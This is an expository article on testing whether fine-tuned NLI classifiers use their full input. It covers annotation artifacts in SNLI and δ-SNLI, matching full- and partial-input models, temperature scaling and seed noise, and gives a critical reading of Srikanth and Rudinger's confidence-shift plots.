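# Testing whether a fine-tuned language model uses its full context by comparing its confidence with and without it

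## Why a high score does not show that a model reads its whole input

Many language tasks require a model to relate two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, a claim and the evidence for it, or a premise and a conclusion. If one text reveals the answer, a model can score well without using the other. Researchers check for this by training a second model on the revealing text alone and comparing it with the model that receives both. They can compare accuracy or, for a finer measure, each model's confidence in the correct answer.

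### Fine-tuned classifiers and their confidence

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, so that the network learns to choose among a few fixed labels. The result is a classifier. It computes one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, writes the function out for a classifier with three labels. If the scores are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability of the first label is

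exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. From here on, its confidence means the probability it assigns to the correct label, even if it picks a different one. In this example, its confidence is 0.67 if the first label is correct and 0.09 if the third is. Accuracy measures only how often the classifier picks the correct label, so giving that label 0.40 and narrowly picking it counts the same as giving it 0.99.

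Fine-tuning adjusts the network to raise its confidence in the correct labels of the training examples, regardless of how it arrives at them. If a single word in one of the two texts predicts the label, relying on that word reduces the training error just as comparing the texts would.

### Two inference tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The judgment rests on what a person would ordinarily conclude, a looser standard than logical proof. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and there may not be a stick.

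Those sentences come from the instructions given to about 2,500 paid online workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The old caption became the premise and each new one a hypothesis. This produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its kind. The labels are reliable. Four more people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and for 98% of those pairs at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed.

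Defeasible inference adds a third sentence, the update, to each of the neutral pairs. An update that makes the hypothesis more likely is a strengthener, and one that makes it less likely is a weakener. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a man is in a dim restaurant, the hypothesis is that he is eating food, and the update is that he is browsing a menu. The update is a weakener because people mostly read menus before the food arrives, though it does not rule the hypothesis out.

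*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset for this task, δ-NLI, by extending three existing datasets. For δ-SNLI, the part built on SNLI, five workers who had passed a qualification test read each pair of premise and hypothesis, and each wrote two updates, a strengthener and a weakener. Updates could not contradict the premise, repeat either sentence or merely negate the hypothesis. About 10,000 pairs yielded some 92,000 updates.

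Srikanth and Rudinger divide every input into a target and a context so that they can discuss both tasks at once. The target is the part that a partial-input model receives in training and testing, and the context is the rest. A full-input model receives both parts at both stages.

| Task | Context | Target | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | premise | hypothesis | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
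| Defeasible NLI | premise and hypothesis | update | strengthener, weakener |

The hypothesis is the target in the NLI row, but in the restaurant example it is part of the context withheld from a partial-input model. That model sees only the target, "He is browsing a menu", and has to say whether it strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. The question has no sensible answer without the hypothesis, yet partial-input models answer both it and the NLI version correctly far more often than they would by guessing.

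### What the workers' habits left behind

Two groups published this finding for NLI in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a neural network instead and reached 69.0%. The best system at the time, which was given both premise and hypothesis, scored 89.3%.

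The reason is how people write false or merely possible captions when asked for hundreds at a time. "Sleeping" contradicts almost anything a person in a photo might be doing, so workers often used it in false captions. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word is tied to a label by the share of its occurrences that fall under that label. For contradiction, the share was 0.88 for "sleeping" and 1.00 for "Nobody", which appeared in 52 of the hypotheses they counted. "Tall" appeared mostly in neutral hypotheses (0.93), because adding an unmentioned detail is an easy way to write something possible but unproven. "Instrument" appeared mostly in entailed ones (0.90), probably because a worker who reads "guitar" can safely generalise.

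Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts, and they traced some of them to the instructions given to workers. The example answers about the dogs replace "dogs" with "animals", describe the scene as "outdoors" and add a purpose, "to catch a stick". All three changes recur throughout the corpus. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. No single cue covers much of the data, and the classifier succeeds by combining many small ones.

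SNLI was an extreme case, but not the only one. Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets, and on six it scored higher than always guessing the most common label. Some of that success had little to do with writing habits. One dataset, generated automatically from earlier annotations, contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge true or false without a premise. A model that gets these right has learned something about the world, though it has not inferred anything from the context. A strong partial-input score is therefore a reason to look for artifacts, but does not by itself show that they exist. δ-SNLI has a milder form of the problem. Rudinger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on updates alone and got 65.1% on a two-label task where always guessing the most common label gives 50.3%.

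The problem is worse when language models write the dataset. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and trained classifiers on the generated hypotheses alone. These classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for human-written hypotheses. The training set GPT-4 generated contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Outside NLI, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reviews similar findings in fact verification, where classifiers given only the claim remain competitive with ones also given the evidence.

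### Could ignore the context, or does ignore it

Gururangan and colleagues concluded, with some evidence, that full-input models score well because they rely heavily on the same artifacts. They split the SNLI test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of the three full-input models they tried scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard.

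However, the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the Hard examples by construction, so a full-input system that merely reproduced its judgements would also score zero. A system that scores 72.7% is doing a good deal more, and the extra information most likely comes from the premise. Artifacts may well account for part of the 20-point gap, but Hard examples may also be harder for ordinary reasons, such as ambiguity or unusual wording, and the split cannot separate these explanations.

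A partial-input score can show that a dataset is solvable without the context, but not whether a particular model ignores the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because the partial-input model is a different model, with different training, from the one whose behaviour is in doubt. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of the field, classifies partial-input baselines as methods for investigating data, but it also says that above-chance baselines suggest that "models learn to exploit" the cues. That is true of the partial-input models, but it still has to be tested for any other model.

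Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate the point with a thought experiment about teaching a person a task from examples that contain artifacts. If the teacher removes the context, the pupil can only learn the artifacts, but if the teacher leaves it in, the pupil may still learn to do the task properly. The analogy is limited because a person usually knows what the task is supposed to be, while a network being fine-tuned has only the labels to go by. Still, it shows that a model that could ignore the context does not necessarily do so. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction in a sentence, stating that success on partial input proves that the data contain a cue but leaves open whether models rely on it.

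A low partial-input score does not rule out artifacts, because some appear only when context and target are read together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding labels in codes split between the two.

Makers of new benchmarks still test whether their tasks can be solved without the full input, now often by prompting a large model instead of training a small one. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of learning from supplied documents, removed the documents from 1,000 sampled tasks, and GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them. This is good evidence that the model did not already know the answers. Prompting is a weaker check for artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two prompted models scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and takes this as a sign of robustness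 to simple artifacts. But a model can learn that "sleeping" points to contradiction only by seeing how a particular set of workers used the word, so the failure of a model that has never trained on the dataset's hypotheses is little evidence of what a fine-tuned one would find.

### Three things "using the context" can mean

Whether the model uses the context is several questions, because the claim that it does can be modest or very ambitious.

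In the weakest sense, a model uses its context if some change to the context changes the model's probabilities. Very crude behaviour meets this definition. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A classifier that only counted shared words would depend on the premise in every example without understanding any of them.

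A stronger claim is that the output depends on the relevant part of the context, which in the restaurant example is "eating food". Changing the hypothesis to "He is about to order" turns the menu from a weakener into a strengthener, while changing "dim" to "bright" should have no effect. A model that reacted to the lighting but not to the new hypothesis would be using the context only in the modest sense. On δ-SNLI, Rudinger and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 81.6% with premise, hypothesis and update, 79.7% when trained without the premise, and 65.1% with the hypothesis removed as well. This suggests that most of what the context adds on this dataset is in the hypothesis, so a test that altered only the premise could easily find no effect in a competent model.

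The most ambitious claim is that the model reasons correctly from the context to the label. Accuracy is poor evidence for this even where artifacts are not the issue. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) broke the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI examples into single facts and tested six large language models on each fact separately. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every fact in it; if it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one. For example, if the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand", a model that answers "contradiction" should also find a contradiction in "men" or in "by hand". GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the six, labelled 89.8% of the full examples correctly, but in roughly one in eight of those correct cases its judgements on the separate facts were inconsistent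 with its overall answer. Some of the mismatch may arise because the isolated facts are awkwardly worded and harder to judge than the original sentence, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, a model can evidently reach the right label from the full input without consistent judgements about the facts that justify it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) treat use of the full input as necessary for inference, but say explicitly that it is not sufficient. Their first experiment compares a full-input and a partial-input model's confidence in the correct label on the same examples. It tests only whether the context makes any difference.

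## Training the two models and making their confidences comparable

The confidence shift on an example is the full-input model's confidence minus the partial-input model's. It measures the context's contribution only if the models differ in nothing but their input. The shift would also change if one model had a weaker network, was tuned less carefully or tended to overstate probabilities, and most of the procedure is meant to rule out these differences.

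### Building the partial-input model

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* divides the work into four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. To measure confidence shifts, the full-input model must also score the same test examples with their context. Neither model can have trained on those examples.

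What the test can find depends on which part of the input is hidden. In one demonstration from the same paper, every SNLI example appears three times, once under each label, with the name of the label in place of the premise. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because it sees each hypothesis equally often with all three labels, but a premise-only model could get every answer right. It is therefore worth hiding each part in turn. In the real SNLI, a premise-only model should do little better than guessing, since workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, but this can't be assumed for datasets without that balance.

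The experimenter has to remove the context from both the training and test examples, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a fixed placeholder. A placeholder works because a model trained with it learns that it carries no information. Deleting premises also leaves some identical hypotheses with conflicting labels. These examples should stay in the training set, since the model learns from the mix of labels how much the hypothesis reveals on its own.

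Some benchmarks consist of test questions only, so they have no training set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) addressed this for questions about images and videos, where the pictures are the hidden context. They split each test set into five parts, fine-tuned a text-only model on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. Random splits can inflate these scores, because questions about the same scene may appear in both the training and scored parts. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene together, the score of a simple classifier on one benchmark fell from 43.0 to 38.8, although the language model's gain from fine-tuning hardly changed (17.9 points before, 17.0 after). In SNLI, the equivalent is to keep the three hypotheses for a premise in the same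 part. A full-input model trained this way needs the same splits.

### Matching the network, the tuning and the training

Both models should start from the same pretrained network. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, BERT, a large pretrained network, reached 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, three points more than fastText, and 88.3% with the premise. Comparing full-input BERT with hypothesis-only fastText would wrongly attribute those three points to the premise, when they come from the better network. The hypothesis-only model should start from the pretrained network, not from the finished full-input model, which has already learned from the premises.

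Tuning means trying several settings, such as different learning rates (how far each training step moves the network), and keeping the one that does best on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples reserved for such decisions. The amount of tuning can decide which of two models looks better. Dodge and colleagues found in *Show Your Work* (2019), cited in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), that a small model may beat a large one after a little tuning and lose to it after more. They recommend reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings tried.

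Srikanth and Rudinger gave both models identical settings, which is one way to be fair. But a learning rate that suits pairs of sentences may not suit single sentences, so it is safer to try the same number of settings for each model and use the best for each. Researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline carefully, and a poorly tuned partial-input model will usually have too little confidence in the correct labels. This inflates the shift and makes the full-input model look more dependent on its context than it is. For the same reason, Brown and colleagues treat a low partial-input score as only a lower bound on what a stronger model could extract.

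The length of training also matters, because confidence can keep changing after accuracy has settled. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked an image classifier's log loss, the average of −log(confidence in the correct label), during training. For part of that time, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified on new examples. The experimenter should therefore use the same rule to stop training both models, for example at the point of lowest log loss on the validation set.

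The training method has an even larger effect. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. For a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on commonsense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 points before further training, 7 after fine-tuning and 24 after reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the model gives that answer a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong. A difference in confidence between two models trained by different methods would therefore be very little evidence that either uses its full context.

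### Why blanking the context is a different test

Elazar and colleagues consider and reject a design that would save compute by using only the full-input model. This design deletes the premises from that model's test examples and checks whether its answers change. An answer might change because the model relied on the premise, or because a hypothesis without a premise is unlike anything in its training, and the result alone doesn't show which.

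An experiment with images shows how large the second effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a network that labelled 76.7% of ordinary photos correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photo with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photos degraded in the same way, and these scored 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input. Sentences are less redundant than photos, so the proportions for a missing premise could be quite different.

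Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. They reply that if the question is about one finished model, removing part of the input is clearly what changed the output, and that a model trained on reduced inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that a model's output on an unfamiliar input depends largely on its random starting values and training settings. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask, a placeholder that never occurred in that training. The model still produces probabilities, but no training example has shaped them. Much the same is true of an NLI model given an empty premise.

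This seems to be the better explanation of what is wrong with blanking. The changed answer reflects something about the model, but not necessarily anything it learned to do with premises. How the words are blanked also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from SNLI examples in five ways, using ten training runs per network. With RoBERTa, the best method preserved up to 5.5 points more accuracy than the third best, although all five removed the same words.

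They also propose a compromise, training a single model on both kinds of input. Each training batch contains every example twice, once whole and once with most of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on whole inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points. An experimenter could similarly train one NLI model on both pairs and bare hypotheses, and take both confidences from it. But this training explicitly rewards the model for answering from the hypothesis alone, so the result may not carry over to a model that always saw the premise in training.

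Retraining still has a limitation that all partial-input baselines share. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one being studied. The comparison therefore measures how much the context adds to what a model can learn from the target alone, and the result describes two models and a dataset.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Two models can agree on every label and still differ in confidence because one overstates its probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 80 of 100 answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Calibration here concerns the probability of the label the classifier picks, whereas confidence means the probability of the correct label, so the two probabilities are the same only when the classifier picks correctly.

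The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by probability, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average probability in the bin|.

Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10 percentage points in most of the networks they tested, and recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides all the classifier's scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With three labels, the probability of the first becomes

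exp(r₁/T) / (exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T) + exp(r₃/T)).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more equal, and lower ones push them towards 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Take a classifier whose scores for the three labels are 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5:

| Temperature | First label | Second label | Third label |
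|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Suppose the full-input model produces these scores and the partial-input model produces scores half as large, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. If the first label is correct, the full-input model's confidence in it is 0.77 and the partial-input model's is 0.57. This is a shift of 0.2, even though the context has not changed the ranking of the labels or their relative distances. If the second or third label is correct, the shift is about −0.1. An overconfident full-input model therefore exaggerates the benefit of context when the model is right and the harm when the model is wrong.

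A factor of two is more than one would expect from two well-trained models on familiar data. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and found a calibration error of only 1.9 points. Using the best temperature, 1.16, reduced the error to 0.8 points. In the example above, that correction lowers confidence in the first label by 0.05. But on two test sets unlike the training data, the best temperatures for BERT and RoBERTa were between 2.8 and 3.6. Miscalibration is therefore a much greater danger when the experimenter trains on one dataset and measures confidence shifts on another.

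To find the temperature, the experimenter freezes the trained network and picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set. This takes seconds, and each model needs its own T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores is guaranteed to leave every predicted label unchanged. They also show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result, so the correction can still be applied if the scores are lost. If a model labels every validation example correctly, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction would make the model certain of everything. The most likely cause is too small a validation set, and requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this overconfidence.

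The partial-input model should still be less confident than the full-input model after calibration, because it has less information. With BERT's accuracies of 70% from the hypothesis and 88% from the full input, two calibrated models would give their chosen labels average probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.88. But a single temperature corrects only overall overconfidence or underconfidence, so a model may still be overconfident when it predicts contradiction and underconfident when it predicts neutral.

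It is sensible to measure the calibration error of both models again after temperature scaling, on examples that were not used to choose T, because both fine-tuning and temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Fine-tuning on labelled answers improved calibration in every comparison Yaldiz and colleagues made, but *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which studied models that generate text, found that it worsened calibration in 112 of 216 configurations and improved it in 104. Classifiers with a few fixed labels probably behave more like the models Yaldiz and colleagues tested. When Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, its calibration error on SNLI rose from 1.9 to 6.4 points, and temperature scaling then raised it to 8.7.

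### How large a shift chance can produce

Two training runs with the same data and settings still produce different models, because each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the initial values of the untrained classification layer and the order of the examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 96.8% of examples on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, but to only 71.8% on RTE, a small entailment dataset. Accuracy on RTE varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 18 points) that some runs had probably failed outright. An experimenter should use the validation set to catch such runs and then repeat them.

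Training runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points between seeds, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Confidence can change even when the predicted label doesn't, so confidence shifts on single examples will vary even more.

The remedy is to train several models of each kind and measure the shifts between models of the same kind. Since these models receive identical inputs, any difference between them is noise, and its typical size is the noise floor. Suppose that on one example five full-input models have confidences of 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.86, and five partial-input models have 0.55, 0.72, 0.61, 0.48 and 0.64. The averages are 0.88 and 0.60, a shift of 0.28. An experimenter with only one model of each kind could have measured a shift anywhere from 0.13 to 0.43. Two partial-input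 models differ by as much as 0.24, so a shift of 0.2 between single models could be noise. Averaging over five seeds reduces the standard error of the shift to about 0.04.

Averaging over a whole test set cancels much of the noise on single examples, so the average shift has a lower floor. The experimenter computes it in the same way, from the average difference between each pair of models of the same kind. Neither floor transfers between datasets. When Brown and colleagues repeated their text-only training, the score on one benchmark stayed between 42.6 and 42.8, while the gain from fine-tuning on another ranged from about 13 to 18 points across runs and splits.

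With thousands of test examples, a few will exceed any noise floor by chance. A reasonable threshold for single examples is the value that 95% of the differences between models of the same kind stay below. About one example in twenty would pass it even if the context had no effect. Extra seeds do not help against miscalibration. If all five full-input models overstate their probabilities to the same degree, they will agree closely, and the noise floor will be low even though every shift is wrong. The experimenter therefore has to get the temperatures right before measuring the floor.

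## Reading the confidence shifts in the SNLI experiment

Srikanth and Rudinger ran the comparison on SNLI and δ-SNLI. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on partial inputs and another on full inputs, then plotted the two models' confidences against each other for every test example. They published the plots and accuracies but no averages, so the result depends a good deal on how one reads the plots.

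### The four models and their accuracies

All four models started from roberta-base, a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After tuning on the validation set, Srikanth and Rudinger trained each model for two epochs, or passes through the training set, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples. For SNLI, this took about 34,000 training steps on a single graphics card.

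| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| δ-NLI, all three parts | 200,694 | 14,968 | 15,414 |
| δ-SNLI | 88,676 | 1,785 | 1,837 |

The SNLI counts include some pairs without a correct label, because no three of the five annotators agreed on one. *Reading Why* (2026), which trains small models on the same corpus, counts 9,824 labelled test pairs, so the SNLI plot can have at most that many points. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI*, each premise appears in only one of the three splits. The full-input model therefore could not have memorised the test premises during training.

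The two models for defeasible inference were trained on all of δ-NLI, where more than half of the examples come from the parts about everyday events and social norms. Srikanth and Rudinger tested them only on δ-SNLI. Both models were trained on the same mixture, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

| Accuracy | SNLI | δ-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input model | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Full-input model | 0.91 | 0.82 |

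The paper's version of this table labels the partial-input row C, which elsewhere in the paper stands for the context. This must be a slip, because the text defines the partial-input model as one that sees only the target, and the numbers make sense only on that reading. Workers wrote hypotheses and updates in balanced sets, so a model given only the context would score about a third on SNLI and about half on δ-SNLI.

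The hypothesis-only model's 0.70 is close to what much larger networks achieve, so the 21-point gap doesn't simply reflect a poor model. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5-XXL, a far bigger model, on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.9%, with between 69.7% and 72.4% on each of the three labels. Proebsting and Poliak got 64% from naive Bayes, which only counts words. Better networks evidently find a little more in the hypotheses, but not nearly enough to reach 0.91.

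The full-input score is also respectable. The highest published result listed on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* is 93.1%, and Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, cite a later model with 94.7%. Some of the remaining errors are probably on pairs whose correct label is a matter of opinion. In one pair, the premise is that a smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds one. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Among the pairs that had five judgments, all five annotators agreed on only 58.3%.

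Neither gap is likely to be due to chance in which examples were tested. If we treat the examples as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point for the SNLI gap and 3 points for the δ-SNLI gap.

### One point per test example

Each point in the plots shows the partial-input model's confidence in the correct label on the horizontal axis and the full-input model's on the vertical axis. For example, the correct label for the update "He is browsing a menu" is weakener. If the partial-input model gives that label 0.55 and the full-input model gives it 0.90, the point is at (0.55, 0.90). The two confidences are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A point's height above the diagonal is its confidence shift, which is 0.35 in this example. Points below the diagonal have a negative shift.

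A model can receive the context and still gain little from it. *Reading Why* describes a classifier that treats each sentence as an unordered bag of words. It scored 65.7% on SNLI with both sentences and 64.8% with the hypothesis alone, probably because it adds up evidence from individual words and cannot detect that a word in the premise matches one in the hypothesis. If one plotted the confidence of this classifier's two versions against each other, most points would probably lie close to the diagonal.

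In the two-label task, a model is right whenever its confidence in the correct label is above 0.5. A vertical and a horizontal line at 0.5 therefore divide the δ-SNLI plot into four quadrants. The accuracies limit how many examples each can contain:

| Quadrant | Partial-input model | Full-input model | Possible share of δ-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | right | right | 47–65% |
| Upper left | wrong | right | 17–35% |
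| Lower right | right | wrong | 0–18% |
| Lower left | wrong | wrong | 0–18% |

The right-hand quadrants must add up to 65% and the upper quadrants to 82%, so the upper left must exceed the lower right by 17 percentage points, or about 310 examples, whatever the exact shares. All points in the upper left are above the diagonal, and all those in the lower right are below it. Part of the density above the diagonal therefore reflects the accuracy gap and is predictable without the plot.

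The plot also shows where the points fall within each quadrant. This is most useful in the upper right, where both models give the correct answer. Accuracy cannot distinguish the models there, but the full-input model may still be more confident.

Srikanth and Rudinger corrected all the confidences by temperature scaling and saw minimal differences in the plots. One would expect this if their temperatures were near the 1.16 that Desai and Durrett found for RoBERTa on SNLI. With two labels, a temperature of 1.16 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.90 into 0.87, which is barely visible on a plot. The correction also cannot move a point into another quadrant of the δ-SNLI plot, because a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature.

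### Why the line at 0.5 fails with three labels

According to the caption, the coloured regions in both plots mark correct predictions by one model or by both. But SNLI has three labels, so a boundary at 0.5 does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. If a model's confidence in the correct label is 0.40, its prediction is correct when the other two labels have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong when they have 0.55 and 0.05. A confidence above 0.5 guarantees a correct prediction and a confidence below one third guarantees a wrong one, but anything in between could be either.

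Lines at 0.5 therefore make both SNLI models look less accurate than they are. The effect is probably larger for the partial-input model, which has less information and should more often spread its probability over several labels. Some points in the upper left of the SNLI plot, where the context seems to have corrected a wrong answer, may be examples that the partial-input model had already labelled correctly with a confidence of, say, 0.45. Temperature scaling can also move a point across the line without changing any prediction. For example, probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 become about 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1.16.

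Srikanth and Rudinger note in an appendix that the 0.5 rule works because defeasible inference has two labels. For the SNLI part of their later experiment they switch to triangular plots, in which each corner stands for one label and a point's position gives all three probabilities. But each point can show only one model's probabilities, which makes it awkward to compare two models. A simpler solution is to keep the square plot and colour each point according to which models labelled the example correctly. The diagonal can stay as it is, since equal confidence in the correct label means a shift of zero however many labels there are.

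### From density above the diagonal to a "hint"

In both plots, more of the density is above the diagonal than below it, so the full-input models are generally more confident in the correct label. The two distributions look different, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to δ-SNLI being the harder task and to RoBERTa's lower overall performance on δ-NLI.

Srikanth and Rudinger say only that the results "hint" that full-input models may be learning to use the context instead of relying too heavily on artifacts in the target. They concede that greater confidence with more input may seem unsurprising, but they report it because a full-input model could have been just as confident without using the context. They also use the word "hint" on their conference poster. In their slides they are bolder, asking whether access to context strengthens a full-input model's confidence even where the partial-input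 model is already correct, and answering "Yes!"

The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The paper introduces the experiment as a test of whether a model becomes more confident "upon supplying" the context, but the experiment compares two separately trained models, one trained with the context and one without it. The firmer claim in the paper's title, that NLI models don't ignore context, rests mainly on the second experiment, which edits the context and checks whether a single model's answer changes.

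### Numbers the plots do not provide

The most obvious omission is the average shift. For δ-SNLI, the accuracies allow a rough estimate if both models are perfectly calibrated. When such a model gives its chosen label a probability q, it is right in a share q of cases, with confidence q in the correct label, and wrong in the rest, with confidence 1 − q. Its average confidence in the correct label is then

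q² + (1 − q)².

For a well-calibrated model with accuracy a, the average probability of the correct label is lowest, at a² + (1 − a)², if the model gives every chosen label the same probability. It is highest, at a, if each chosen label has a probability of either 1 or 0.5. The average is therefore between 0.55 and 0.65 for the partial-input model and between 0.70 and 0.82 for the full-input model, so the average shift could be between about 0.05 and 0.28. With good calibration, the accuracies guarantee a positive shift, but a shift of 0.05 and one of 0.28 would give very different impressions of how much the context contributes. Srikanth and Rudinger could easily have calculated the actual shift from the probabilities they had.

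An average shift would also need a confidence interval. One could draw premises at random with replacement, keep all the examples belonging to each, recompute the average shift, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It reflects variation from the choice of test examples but not from the random seed, which requires repeated training to measure. Srikanth and Rudinger report the best accuracy of five runs for the editing experiment, but not how much the runs differed in either experiment.

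A more serious gap is that the plots include all test examples, with no separate figure for those the partial-input model already gets right, which are the subject of the question on the slides. In a typical case from the poster, the premise describes track runners bracing to take off, the hypothesis says the runners are sitting on an airplane, and the label is contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger mark the hypothesis as containing an artifact. If a hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.85, the full-input model can add at most 0.15, whether or not it has compared the two sentences. Large shifts have to come mostly from examples where the partial-input model did badly, so the average shift over the whole test set could be substantial even if confidence didn't change on examples like this one.

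If an experimenter picks out the examples that one partial-input model labelled correctly, the selection favours those on which that training run happened to be lucky. Its confidence on them will be higher than a typical run's, so the measured shift will be too small. Selecting the examples with one run and measuring the shift with others avoids this problem.

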